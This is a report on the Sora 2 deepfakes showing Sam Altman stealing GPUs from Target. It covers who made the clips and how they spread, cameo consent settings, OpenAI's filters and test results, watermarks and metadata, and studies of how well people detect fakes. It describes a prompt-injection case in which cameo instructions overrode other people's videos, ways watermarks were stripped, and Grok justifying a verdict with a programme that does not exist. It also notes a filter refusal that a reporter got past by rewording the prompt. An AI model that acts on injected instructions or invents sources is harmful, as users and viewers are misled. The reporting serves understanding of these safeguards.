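# The Sora 2 deepfakes of Sam Altman stealing GPUs from Target

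## What did the clips show, who made them and how far did they spread?

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a video model called Sora 2 and a social app called Sora. The same day, a deepfake began to circulate showing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stealing a graphics card from a branch of Target, the American retail chain, in fake security-camera footage. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, image or sound that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Within days other people had made more, showing Altman robbing a cartoon character or an animation studio, or begging for hardware through a doorbell camera.

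Sora 2 turned a written description into a short video with matching speech and sound effects. OpenAI's first Sora model, from February 2024, had produced no sound. *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the launch announcement, also described better physics, such as a missed basketball shot bouncing off the backboard where older models might have moved the ball straight to the hoop. The app closely resembled TikTok, except that everything in the feed was AI-generated. NPR (2025), which tried it in the first days, described a stream of ten-second videos with a small text box for making new ones.

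At first, the Sora app was available only on iOS in the United States and Canada, and new users needed an invitation. Each user could invite four friends, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora app is real but you'll need an invite*. OpenAI closed the product on 26 April 2026.

Sora's cameo feature let users record their face and voice once and then allow others to put that likeness into videos. Altman had made his available to everyone on the app.

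The stolen goods are GPUs, or graphics processing units, which are chips that engineers first designed to draw images on a screen. People who play computer games still buy them in shops, on cards that slot into a PC. The same kind of chip now trains and runs AI models, and companies like OpenAI need enormous numbers of them. Running a trained model to produce output, such as a video, is called inference.

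### The clip and its joke

The footage looks like it came from a shop's surveillance camera and is convincing apart from some garbled lettering. Altman takes a graphics card from a display and tries to leave with the box, but a security guard stops him. He clutches the card and pleads, "Please, I really need this for Sora inference—this video is too good." The wording comes from PC Gamer's launch-day report, *Apparently the most popular clip on OpenAI's new AI video app Sora* (2025). Tangermann (2025) described much the same scene in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Generates Realistic Videos of People Shoplifting* and read it as a joke about OpenAI's frantic bidding for AI hardware.

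That bidding had just made headlines. On 22 September OpenAI and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of data centres, which would need millions of GPUs. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into use (OpenAI, 2025). The joke in the clips was that Altman, whose company was expecting millions of GPUs, was caught stealing one. PC Gamer also saw a joke in the financing, because Nvidia was one of the investors whose money was paying for OpenAI's chips.

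The deal turned out to be looser than its usual label, "$100 billion partnership", suggested. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said the sum was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider each funding round separately. But when the clip appeared, the $100 billion figure was a week old and well known in the industry.

The joke also depends on the word "inference". The fictional Altman wants the card to run Sora, the program that is generating him, and "this video" is presumably the one the viewer is watching. The joke drew on a real shortage of processing power. OpenAI warned at launch that free use of Sora 2 was "subject to compute constraints". Field (2025), in *I’ve fallen into Sora’s slippery slop*, recalled that a first attempt to make a video produced only a notice about "heavy load" and a suggestion to try again later.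 About ten days after the launch, the real Altman told the live technology talk show TBPN that he had changed how he spent his days to "just go get more compute".

It is unclear whether the punchline, the plea to the guard, was in the prompt or came from the software. Bill Peebles, who headed Sora, said in the same interview that a prompt of only a few words could produce a story with a beginning, a middle and an end, and that a language model could fill in details behind the scenes.

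### An insider's video, then everyone else's

Gabriel Petersson, an OpenAI employee, made the best-known deepfake of Altman and posted it on X on 30 September with the caption "cctv footage of sam stealing gpus at target for sora inference". OpenAI's credits for Sora 2 list him among the researchers.

Users made the clips that followed, but the one people remember came from Petersson, an OpenAI researcher. Many retellings attribute that one to users too. *OpenAI, Meta Diversify AI Product Lines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Altman opened up his likeness, "inspiring his audience" to make clips of him shoplifting GPUs at Target. PC Gamer noted Petersson's job but still presented his clip as an example of users taking control of a person's likeness away from them.

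Petersson also had access before the public did. OpenAI said the Sora team had been playing with the likeness feature for several months, and that the whole company had received the app the week before launch. The clip may therefore be older than its post on X.

*Sora 2 Is Generating Videos That Brutally Mock Sam Altman* (Landymore, 2025) describes two other videos from the launch. OpenAI's announcement video starred an AI-generated Altman, and Altman shared a slapstick video that an engineer had made with Sora, in which the engineer and Altman struggle to reach the launch on time. Making fun of Altman with Sora was evidently acceptable at OpenAI that week. But Petersson presented the shoplifting clip as his own and boasted about its likes, and nothing in the post suggests that the company had ordered it.

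Other clips of Altman stealing GPUs "appeared immediately" on the app, according to PetaPixel's *People Are Making AI Videos of Sam Altman Stealing Content*. One X user posted a clip with its prompt, which asked for Altman stealing Nvidia GPUs from the Pokémon character Pikachu. Landymore lists one of Altman begging for GPUs through a doorbell camera. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora app floods feeds with AI Sam Altman deepfakes*, described a Target clip in which the police catch Altman and he pleads to keep the hardware. This could equally be a separate video or a loose description of Petersson's that calls the guard a policeman.

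It is hard to know how many of these people were copying Petersson. The app's Remix function let users make new versions of someone else's video with almost no effort. But OpenAI's demand for chips was an obvious subject for jokes that autumn, and many users could have had the idea independently.

In the sharpest of the imitations, posted on 1 October by an X user called PJ Ace, Altman steals drawings instead of GPUs. He films himself taking them from the headquarters of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house of the director Hayao Miyazaki, and says with a grin, "Free art, baby!" Earlier in 2025 ChatGPT's image generator had set off a craze for pictures in the Ghibli style, and many artists accuse OpenAI of training its models on their work without permission. OpenAI calls the practice fair use. The Ghibli clip repeats the artists' complaint, whereas Petersson's clip is hard to take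 as an accusation because OpenAI pays for its GPUs.

Many of the other videos had nothing to do with theft. Landymore listed odd ones that showed Altman wearing a cat suit at the office, visiting a doctor who is also Altman, and acting as the overlord of a contest for "a single bowl of slop". Some accounts on X existed only to collect such videos.

### How many people saw them

The claim that the shoplifting video was the most popular on the app comes from Petersson. He wrote above the clip, "i have the most liked video on sora 2 right now", and added that he would enjoy the moment while it lasted. PC Gamer and PetaPixel both attributed the claim to him and gave no number of likes.

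He was well placed to see the ranking, and there is no particular reason to doubt him. However, Heath (2025), in *OpenAI made AI Vine*, noted on 1 October that the user base was still quite small and had until then consisted only of OpenAI employees. Two days later, Field's feed was still essentially OpenAI staff parodying themselves and the company, along with instructional videos and a few animals. Many of the first likes probably came from OpenAI staff, who would enjoy a joke about "Sora inference" more than most people.

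The app was also still small when Petersson posted his boast, so there was little competition for most-liked video. Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* cites third-party estimates of around 164,000 downloads in the first two days, and people who downloaded the app still needed an invitation to make videos. Use grew quickly. By Friday 3 October Sora was the top free app in Apple's App Store, and about a week later Peebles put the number of weekly users at close to 2 million. He also said that 70% of users were making videos, while one of the hosts recalled that the usual figure for social media was about 1%. That partly explains how quickly the imitations appeared.

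The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley's hottest new social network* (2025), a reprint of a Washington Post report, supports the clip's popularity independently of Petersson. It opens with security footage of a famous tech CEO shoplifting and places it among the most popular videos on the app. Although the report names neither Altman nor Petersson, the description hardly fits any other clip. It is therefore safe to say that the clip was among the most popular in the app's first days, but the claim that it was the most liked rests on Petersson's post alone and, if true, held only briefly.

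Most people who know the clip probably saw it on X rather than in the Sora app. An account called FearBuck reposted it there on 1 October, calling it the most viral video on Sora 2. The same day, Min Choi, who shares AI videos on X, put it first in a thread headed "100% AI", which BGR's *16 Mind-Blowing Sora 2 Videos Show How Advanced OpenAI's New Model Is* then drew on. Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* named it among the early viral examples. The clip also reached India, where the newsletter Deepfake Watch led *OpenAI Doubles Down On Deepfake Slop Arms Race* with it a few days later.

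No reliable view count for the clip has turned up. PC Gamer, PetaPixel, Axios and Tangermann all covered it without giving a figure. The circulating figure of about 2.5 million views across X and YouTube Shorts appears on the programming blog Finxter, in a list of the five most viewed Sora 2 videos. The blog does not explain which posts it counted, and it describes Altman nervously stuffing AI chips into his jacket, which does not happen in Petersson's clip. Its figure is not evidence that the clip drew millions of views, though that would not be surprising given how many large accounts shared it.

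The same entry states that the clip "fooled thousands", again without support. The first-hand evidence is much thinner. *Sora 2 may be the ChatGPT moment for video generation* (Gargate Osorio and The PyCoach, 2025) describes one viewer who was scrolling through a feed on the morning of 2 October and saw what looked like security footage of Altman stealing a box of GPUs. It seemed incredibly real at first, but the viewer then realised it was a Sora 2 video.

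Others must have had the same experience, and anyone who stayed fooled would not have written about it. But the posts that spread the clip made lasting deception less likely. Petersson's post mentioned Sora twice. FearBuck's repost named Sora 2, Choi's was labelled as AI, and a third, which asked whether this was "the future of AI crime", praised Sora 2's realism. Anyone who saw the clip through these posts and read the caption knew it was AI-generated. PrimeTimer collected reactions on X from people who also knew, one of whom remarked that the most viral Sora video of the first day was "fake crime".

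### What Altman and Target said

Altman took the videos lightly, at least in public. On 1 October he wrote that watching a feed full of memes of himself was "way less strange" than he had expected, and added, "Not sure what to make of this." His post was about the videos of him in general, not the shoplifting clips in particular.

On TBPN, a host asked for favourite Sora posts. Altman first mentioned the ones of him "stealing GPUs or doing other crazy things to get GPUs", which he said had been funny, and then some beautiful, fantastic scenes that had recently appeared in his feed. Peebles preferred the jokes about the investor Mark Cuban and the television show *Shark Tank*.

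There is no reason to think Altman was pretending, but he was hardly neutral, since he had come on the programme to promote what he called a "ten day old product" and the clips were among its best advertising. Landymore thought Altman had almost certainly known what would happen to his likeness and could have prevented it.

Target, where the theft in the clips is set, appears not to have commented publicly on them. Neither Tangermann nor PC Gamer quotes the company, and no statement from it has surfaced elsewhere.

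## What had Altman agreed to, and what limits did OpenAI set?

Altman had agreed to let any Sora user put him in a video without his approval. He could have prevented most of these videos by choosing a different setting in the app. OpenAI limited what people could make, but its strictest limits concerned sex, violence and people who had not agreed to appear, so a joke video of Altman shoplifting apparently broke none of them.

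### How a cameo worked

To make a cameo, a user recorded a short video in the iPhone app, turning their head in different directions and saying a sequence of numbers, according to Field (2025), *OpenAI made a TikTok for deepfakes*, which was based on a briefing by OpenAI staff. The numbers guarded against impersonation, because old footage of someone else was unlikely to include them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts Sora 2 AI video generator app with sound and self-insertion* calls these checks "audio challenges". The reviewer in Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network* got a surprisingly good likeness of face and body from the recording, but the voice was right only some of the time.

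The owner then chose who could use the cameo. OpenAI's product page *Characters* lists four options: "Only me", "People I approve", "Mutuals" (users who follow each other) and "Everyone". Whatever they chose, owners could see every video that included them, even other people's drafts. They could delete any of these videos and could withdraw someone's access at any time.

OpenAI promised that all this put users "in control of your likeness end-to-end". The promise began "With cameos" in the original announcement, which Tangermann quoted, but in OpenAI's online copy it now begins "With characters". eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* reports that Cameo, an app that sells videos from celebrities, had sued OpenAI over the name. The lawsuit probably explains the change, though OpenAI's page gives no reason.

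Reports from the launch disagree about whether owners had to approve a video before it appeared. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that the app notified owners, who could then "approve the usage or delete the video", which suggests that each video needed approval. But according to Field, OpenAI staff told reporters that owners could view drafts without having to approve them, though the company might require approval in future. OpenAI's launch documents mention viewing, deleting and reporting videos, but not approving them. Field's version is almost certainly right, which means that a video could appear and spread before the person in it had seen it.

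### What Altman's setting allowed

Altman chose "Everyone", as ForkLog's *Users Flood Sora with Sam Altman Deepfakes* reported. Field found that many OpenAI employees had done the same.

Tangermann wrote at the time that it "remains unclear" whether Altman had consented to Petersson's videos. The setting partly answers this, because it gave every user, including Petersson, permission to make videos with Altman's face and voice. But it does not show that Altman knew about the shoplifting idea, saw a draft or liked it, and there is no sign that Petersson asked him. If the clip dates from the internal trial, nobody outside OpenAI could have checked Altman's settings at the time. Altman later said the GPU clips were funny, which shows that he accepted the joke afterwards but not that he had agreed to it beforehand.

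Sora's audience settings let people choose who could put them in videos, but not which particular videos they appeared in. If someone opened their cameo to the whole app, their likeness could be made to do just about anything, according to CCStartup's *OpenAI's Sora 2 adds tools to prevent unauthorized deepfakes* (2025). The Verge's *Sora provides better control over videos featuring your AI self* (2025) described the controls as "pretty much a yes or no" for each group of people, and used the videos of Altman stealing, rapping and grilling a dead Pikachu to illustrate the danger.

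Altman told reporters on 6 October that he had thought people would either want a public cameo or not want one, according to *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025). Instead, he found that many had "in-between" feelings. They were willing to let strangers use their likeness but did not want it to say offensive things.

Altman could easily be relaxed about the difference because he was promoting the app, the jokes were mostly about his company's well-known demand for chips, and few people would believe that he needed to shoplift one. Justine Ezarik, a YouTuber known as iJustine, made the same choice and got worse results. In the first hours after the launch, she posted on Sora that her face was "open to anyone" who wanted to make a video with her, adding "so don't abuse it". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that users quickly put her into all kinds of scenes. An account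 called "JustineLover" posted a series of clips in which sticky white liquid splattered her.

Ezarik had clearly agreed to appear in strangers' videos, but not in these. The "Everyone" setting gave her no way to record the condition she had attached. The account later came down, and she wrote in an email that she was glad this had happened "before it even showed up in my feed". So her right to see every video of herself did not mean that she saw these before other people did. She monitored her cameo to "delete anything that crosses a line", which could be a lot of work for someone with many fans.

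In his launch post, *Sora 2*, Altman wrote that OpenAI could imagine many ways such a service "could be used for bullying". He also mentioned protections against deepfakes that misuse people's likenesses.

Deletion was the main remedy for a video that had already appeared, but it worked only inside Sora. Users could download videos and post them anywhere, and Petersson put his clip on X on launch day. If Altman had deleted it from Sora that evening, the copy on X and any copies other users had saved would have remained. He would then have had to ask X, or each person who had posted it, to take it down. Withdrawing access stopped people from making new videos but could not recall old ones.

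OpenAI tried to make videos harder to copy. It blocked screen recording in the app, but Field found that recording still worked when a video was open in a phone's web browser. OpenAI also stopped people from downloading drafts that contained someone's likeness, which helped with unpublished videos but could not remove published ones that had reached other sites.

### How a fake theft got past the rules

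OpenAI's best-known rule was that Sora would not depict public figures unless they had made a cameo and allowed its use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who disliked much else about the app, called this rule "highly reasonable" in *Sora and The Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*. OpenAI seems to have enforced it quite strictly for living politicians. When Field and colleagues asked for a "young firebrand congresswoman", Sora rejected the request until they changed the words to "politician". Disputes over Martin Luther King Jr. and the actor Bryan Cranston later exposed gaps in the rule, but the Altman clips were within it because he had an open cameo.

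OpenAI also had rules for users. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company's safety document for the model, lists bans on using someone's likeness without permission, on content that "threatens, harrasses, or defames others", and on misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud. New users had to tick boxes promising, among other things, not to depict people without their consent.

Petersson's clip is hard to fit under any of these bans. He had permission to use Altman's likeness. Defamation roughly means damaging someone's reputation with a false claim of fact, but Petersson's post made clear that the theft was a Sora video, so he was neither making such a claim nor misleading anyone.

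But if someone had posted the same file with the caption "OpenAI chief caught shoplifting" and no mention of Sora, the post could well have broken the rules on both defamation and deception. The software could not have taken the caption into account, because people write captions after the video exists. OpenAI acknowledged this general problem in the system card, writing that some misuse was "more contextual" and that judging it required additional information. For such cases, OpenAI relied on user reports and a combination of automated and human review.

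Sora used classifiers, models that sort material into allowed and disallowed, to check the prompt before making a video. Afterwards it checked the frames, a transcript of the speech and a written description of the scene. Videos of real people went through extra classifiers for non-consensual nudity, graphic violence and "certain fraudulent purposes", which OpenAI did not specify. The shoplifting clip, in which a guard stops a man with a box, has no nudity or graphic violence.

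Other users made clips of Altman stealing GPUs soon after the launch, so the public version of Sora 2 evidently allowed them. As a member of the Sora team, Petersson might have had access to a version with looser filters, but that would not explain the other users' clips.

Sora's filters allowed fake videos of Altman stealing, but they could be strict about other subjects. When Field asked for a video of herself "running through a meadow", Sora refused because the result might include "suggestive or racy material". It accepted "frolicking" instead.

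### What OpenAI tested

The system card includes test results for the filters. OpenAI collected thousands of prompts that testers had written to get forbidden content out of the model. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which tries to do whatever the user asks, and graded the resulting videos. It then measured how much unsafe material its filters caught and how much harmless material they let through.

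| Type of content | Unsafe content blocked | Harmless content allowed | Unsafe videos let past, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | about 40 |
| Sexual, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 16 |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 3 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 49 |
| Political persuasion that broke the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% | about 45 |
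| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | about 32 |

The last column follows from the first. If the filters block 95.10% of violent videos, they miss 49 out of 1,000. The figure covers violence and gore in general, since only sexual content has a separate row for real people's likenesses.

The 5% figure for violent requests comes from testers who were trying to beat the system, and it measures the checks on finished videos. In normal use, Sora also checked the prompt first and would have stopped some requests there, so 5% isn't the share of violent requests that succeeded on the app. But the app grew so quickly that even a small failure rate could let through a lot of videos.

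The more important problem for the Altman clips is that the table has no row for impersonation, defamation or invented crimes. The testers may have tried these, because their list of subjects included "wrongdoing" and the use of likenesses. But OpenAI published no overall score for either subject, so nobody outside the company can tell how often Sora would have refused to show a real person committing a crime.

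Such a score would also have been hard to define. A grader can usually tell from the video alone whether it contains gore, but to grade the shoplifting clip, OpenAI would have had to decide whether a realistic fake theft was unsafe in itself or only when someone presented it as real. OpenAI wrote that some deceptive content is "not easily detectable by classifiers" and hoped that watermarks and metadata showing a video's origin would reduce the risk.

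### How the controls changed

Besides choosing an audience, owners could write instructions for how their cameo should look or behave. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) gave the example of always wearing a fedora. Within days, users found that these instructions could also change parts of other people's videos that had nothing to do with the owner's likeness. The software developer Willison (2025) reported on 3 October that Sora apparently just added the instructions to the prompt for the whole video. Theo Browne, who noticed the problem, wrote an instruction that every character spoke Spanish and knew no English, and Sora applied it to everyone in the video. Another of his instructions made everyone except him less than three feet tall.

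This is a case of prompt injection, in which text meant for a limited purpose overrides a model's other instructions. Here it gave owners too much power over other people's videos, which is the opposite of Ezarik's problem. But if Sora treated an owner's wishes as more prompt text, the feature may also have been unreliable protection, because the model might not have followed them.

OpenAI's first new restrictions nevertheless relied on written instructions. On Sunday 5 October, Peebles announced that owners could now tell Sora what their cameo must not do. Field quoted his examples, "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary" and "don't let me say this word". Peebles said many people wanted to let everyone use their cameos but control how they were used. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora* described the change as a response to criticism of abusive deepfakes.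 Peebles also promised to keep making the restrictions more robust.

In principle, Altman could now have kept his cameo open while banning videos of himself committing crimes. There is no evidence he wanted to, and OpenAI published no figures on how reliably such bans worked.

Owners also had to think of each restriction themselves. In late October, Willison (2025) wrote about the journalist Katie Notopoulos, who had opened her cameo to everyone. A stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's profile contained only videos of women with big, pregnant bellies, and Notopoulos recognised it as fetish content. Few people would think to ban pregnancy in advance. Willison doubted that any classifier could solve the problem, given how many fetishes there are. The video might look innocent to anyone who had not seen the rest of the profile.

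By March 2026 OpenAI offered a broader option called Strict mode, which didn't require owners to write a list. It limited major changes to a person's appearance, kept traits such as religion and gender presentation broadly consistent, and restricted "embarrassing situations", according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) and the page on characters. A fake arrest for shoplifting would seem to count as embarrassing, as might many of the other Altman videos.

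Even so, Strict mode might not have stopped Petersson. Owners had to switch it on, and OpenAI described it as tighter limits for users the owner did not follow. If Altman followed Petersson, his own employee, on Sora, which is quite possible, those limits would not have applied to the clip that started the joke.

In the same March document, OpenAI described a looser rule for photographs. At launch it had restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people. Altman had said in October that OpenAI was starting conservatively and would "find ways to allow more over time". Now users could turn photos of family and friends into videos after declaring that everyone shown had consented. The people in the photos no longer had to turn their heads and read out numbers. OpenAI applied stricter content limits to these videos than to cameos and always added a watermark when users shared them.

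## Could a viewer tell that the footage was fake?

A viewer who looked closely at Petersson's clip could tell that it was fake, because Sora 2 still had trouble rendering text. The sign on the display reads "gratics cards", and the letters on the security guard's shirt are misshapen, as PC Gamer pointed out on launch day. But the rest of the picture was convincing, and people rarely study a shop sign while watching a joke. Most viewers probably relied on the plot instead, since they recognised Altman and knew he had no need to shoplift.

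### Why security footage suits a fake

Real security footage is often blurry and badly lit, with small lettering that nobody can read, so viewers who notice a smudged face or a strange word may blame the camera. Creative Bloq's *AI video is entering a truly troubling era* made this point about grainy security shots and shaky phone videos in general, arguing that the AI doesn't have to be flawless because nobody expects such footage to look perfect. A fixed camera probably helps too, since the shelves and floor stay in place throughout.

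Blur also hides the details people use to check a video. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. Commenters looked at shadows, reflections and splashing water, and one dismissed a video because "Ducks don't have hands." Others admitted they had briefly forgotten the videos were fake. The comments don't show how common this was, because the researchers chose videos with at least ten comments and ignored very short comments.

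Field, who reports on AI, found it tough to tell some of the videos of Altman and his employees from reality. Altman's fame helped viewers spot fakes because they could ask whether he would really do such a thing, but it didn't make the footage look any less real. That question only helps if the plot is absurd. Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, showed a reporter a fake in which Altman says that copyright cases have made it impossible to keep OpenAI afloat. According to 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, it looked real and had no watermark. An investor might well have believed it, at least for a few minutes.

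Viewers would have had even fewer clues if the clip had shown an unknown man stealing a graphics card. The story wouldn't have seemed odd, and they wouldn't have known whether he was the sort of person to do it. The only clues would have been the sign and the shirt, and another video generated from the same prompt might not have had them.

### How well people do in tests

In the best available study of how well people recognise Sora-era AI video, participants did only somewhat better than chance. For *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 973 American adults in November 2025 and showed each of them 18 silent videos, nine AI-generated and nine real. The AI clips came from Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney, and showed everyday scenes related to health, the environment and entertainment. The researchers matched each AI clip with real footage of the same subject.

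The participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61.5% of the AI clips and mistook the other 38.5% for real footage.

People scrolling through a feed might do worse than the participants, who knew that some of the videos were fake and saw each clip play in a loop while they decided. On the other hand, the researchers made the task harder by picking AI clips that looked realistic and removing the sound. In Petersson's clip, the sound is a strong clue for anyone who doesn't watch it on mute, because a real shoplifter would be unlikely to tell a guard about "Sora inference".

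Participants also predicted their own scores. Their average guess, 61.9%, was almost exactly right, but the weakest quarter expected 59% and scored 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and scored 82%. Some of this is luck, because with only 18 clips each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in scores, and the actual figure was 13.7. Many of the participants who seemed overconfident may have just been unlucky.

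Participants also overestimated how they ranked against other people, by about 13 percentile points on average. Those who were overconfident in their answers were more willing to share the videos, especially ones they believed were real. This is a correlation, and the researchers asked about sharing right after asking whether the video was AI-generated, which may have affected the answers.

Viewers did worse in an earlier, smaller study. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. Overall accuracy was 60%, but it was only 43% for clips generated from a written description alone, the closest match to Sora, which means people called these clips real more often than not. There were only six such clips, all from Veo 3, and the researchers had chosen the best of several attempts, so a few unusually good clips could explain the result.

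Sarfraz and colleagues found that people also mistook real footage for fake 36% of the time, and about half the time when it showed natural scenery. Watching AI videos may make this worse. In *Seeing is not believing*, a study of 100 people, one group first watched videos clearly labelled as AI-generated, while the other watched real ones. Both groups then watched real videos, and the group that had seen AI videos was more doubtful about them.

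AI-generated still images have become harder to spot, which suggests that video will too. Das found in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults recognise 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated images, told the radio station WBUR in December 2025 that people could no longer reliably identify fake images or voices, and that he expected video to reach the same point within a year.

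### What OpenAI added to the videos

OpenAI had three ways of marking or tracing a Sora video, and they worked quite differently once the file left the app.

The visible watermark was a small moving logo, a cloud with cartoon eyes. Viewers could see it without special software, and because it was part of the picture, it stayed when someone copied or reposted the video. But anyone who altered the picture could remove it.

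The C2PA metadata was a signed record inside the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* explains that the standard uses cryptographic signatures, which let software check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it since. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) examined a Sora file whose record mentioned Sora and included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

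A note in a video's metadata can be lost without changing how the video looks. OpenAI's help page *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* says that platforms, editing tools and file conversions can remove the metadata. A missing note doesn't show whether a video is real or fake, since many real videos never had one either.

OpenAI's internal search tools could trace a video by its images or sound. They presumably worked even if someone had removed the logo and the metadata, which would make them the hardest of the three to evade. OpenAI said they had "high accuracy", but its launch documents gave no error rate. More importantly, the public could not use them, so someone who saw the Altman clip on X could not check it this way.

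### Which videos had a watermark

OpenAI said in its launch post that "all outputs carry a visible watermark". In the system card, published the same day, it promised only a moving watermark on videos downloaded from the app or the website. The next day a spokesperson, Leah Anise, told Field that downloads from the website might not have one if the user paid for ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive plan for individuals. PC Gamer had reported that Sora 2 clips had no watermarks.

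The launch post was too sweeping. The system card, which makes an exception for Pro users, fits the evidence best. A watermark mattered mainly once a video left the app, since every video inside it was AI-generated. PC Gamer was wrong about Sora 2 clips in general, because both Field and 404 Media saw watermarked ones. But it was writing on launch day, when many of the clips in circulation came from OpenAI and its staff, and those may well have been unmarked.

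It is unclear whether Petersson's upload had a watermark. PC Gamer included his post in the same article, which suggests that it had none, but the remark was about Sora 2 clips in general. As an employee with early access, he may also have downloaded the video before the public rules applied.

Field also wrote that the watermark was small enough to miss at first, and that staff at The Verge had already noticed many apparent Sora videos on X without one. Peebles said on 5 October that the team was working on making the watermark "clearer and more visible", Field reported.

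OpenAI later promised less about watermarks. By March 2026 it wrote that "many outputs" had moving watermarks, which by then included the creator's name. It still said that all Sora videos had C2PA metadata.

That second promise is also doubtful. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests in which Sora videos had the metadata only if the user downloaded them without the visible watermark. If this is right, ordinary users got videos with the logo but no metadata. However, The Washington Post found metadata in its file. *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, an article in The Decoder, also reports finding it in January 2026 when a video was saved with Sora's download button, but not when it was saved another way. All three could be correct if the two news outlets downloaded copies without the visible watermark, or if OpenAI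 changed its practice between the tests.

The version of Sora that software developers built into their own products was another exception. It added neither the logo nor the metadata, according to The Washington Post. This did not break the promise in the system card, which covered only OpenAI's own products, but it is hard to reconcile with the phrase "all Sora videos".

### What happened to the marks outside the app

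The visible watermark was easy to remove. Within a week of the launch, 404 Media tested three websites that offered to remove it, and all three did so cleanly within seconds. NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* reported that a free tool took about four minutes to do the same.

Farid told 404 Media that this was "predictable", because similar services had appeared within hours of earlier models. He and Tobac still wanted companies to use watermarks, which Tobac called "the bare minimum". That seems right, because a logo is enough to inform viewers when the person posting the video isn't trying to deceive them, as with most of the Altman jokes, but does little to stop someone who is.

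The metadata was even less reliable, though nobody tried to remove it. In October 2025 The Washington Post posted its Sora video to eight large social platforms with the default settings. None of them kept the metadata or let users see it. Only YouTube showed a notice, "Altered or synthetic content," and viewers had to open the video's description to find it. The Post used a single clip, so the test can't show how often each platform failed, but since all eight did, there is little doubt that failure was common.

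Petersson's clip spread on X, which was probably one of the eight, since the Post asked it for comment. X belonged to the coalition behind the standard when it was called Twitter, but it left after Elon Musk bought it. So even if Petersson's file had perfect metadata, people on X probably saw no sign of it.

Larger tests found that platforms labelled some AI content. In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator ran a second round in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images.

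Those figures cover both images and videos, made with tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta, so they are not success rates for Sora. Some failures began with the companies that made the content. Meta, for example, did not seem to add the metadata to its own AI images and videos.

OpenAI did not answer 404 Media or the Post. It told WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?* in a December 2025 statement that downloaded Sora videos included "visible, dynamic watermarks and C2PA provenance metadata" and that it had internal systems for recognising its own videos. It also said it acted against deceptive use and would help make such signals "more consistent and effective across the industry". OpenAI could not force X or Instagram to keep the metadata, but the exception for Pro users was its own choice, and the statement did not mention it.

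### Whether software could do better

Detection software looks for traces of AI in the video itself, so in principle it doesn't need a watermark or metadata. But detectors may learn to rely on the watermark, because it is the easiest way to recognise the AI videos they are trained on.

*RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) tested whether detectors rely on watermarks, using 3,000 real videos and 3,500 AI-generated ones, including 1,070 from Sora 2. The researchers trained most of the ten detectors on real videos and watermarked AI videos. All ten caught fewer fakes when the AI videos had no watermark, by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. The drop was 11 to 14 points for Sora 2 videos, compared with 3 to 6 for two other generators, Pika and Open-Sora 2. The researchers attribute the larger drop to Sora 2's more prominent logo.

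Removing a logo can leave traces that might also affect a detector's results. To check, Wang and colleagues altered a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture. That lowered the detectors' scores by 2 points at most, so the missing logo itself explains most of the drop seen when logos were removed.

The researchers also added a fake Sora 2 watermark to real videos. This made nine of the ten detectors more likely to call the real footage AI-generated, by up to 9 points, although for one of the nine the change was too small to rule out chance. Someone could add a Sora logo to genuine footage of a theft to make it look fake, and this would probably fool a human viewer more easily than the software.

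The best detector caught 78% of AI videos with the watermark and 69% without it, so it relied on other evidence as well. But it also wrongly flagged about 14% of ordinary real videos. If 10 out of every 1,000 videos on a platform were fakes without a watermark, the detector would catch about 7 of them and flag about 135 real videos. Only one warning in twenty would be correct, so a platform could hardly use the detector to label people's videos.

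General chatbots did much worse. In a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of the Sora fakes. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, classified one video as authentic because it supposedly came from "Sora News", a programme that does not exist. NewsGuard noted that neither OpenAI nor xAI claims its chatbot can detect AI videos, but a viewer who doubts a clip might well ask one anyway.

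In May 2026, about three weeks after Sora closed, OpenAI announced a public tool for checking whether a piece of media was AI-generated.

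## What harms did critics fear, and which ones followed?

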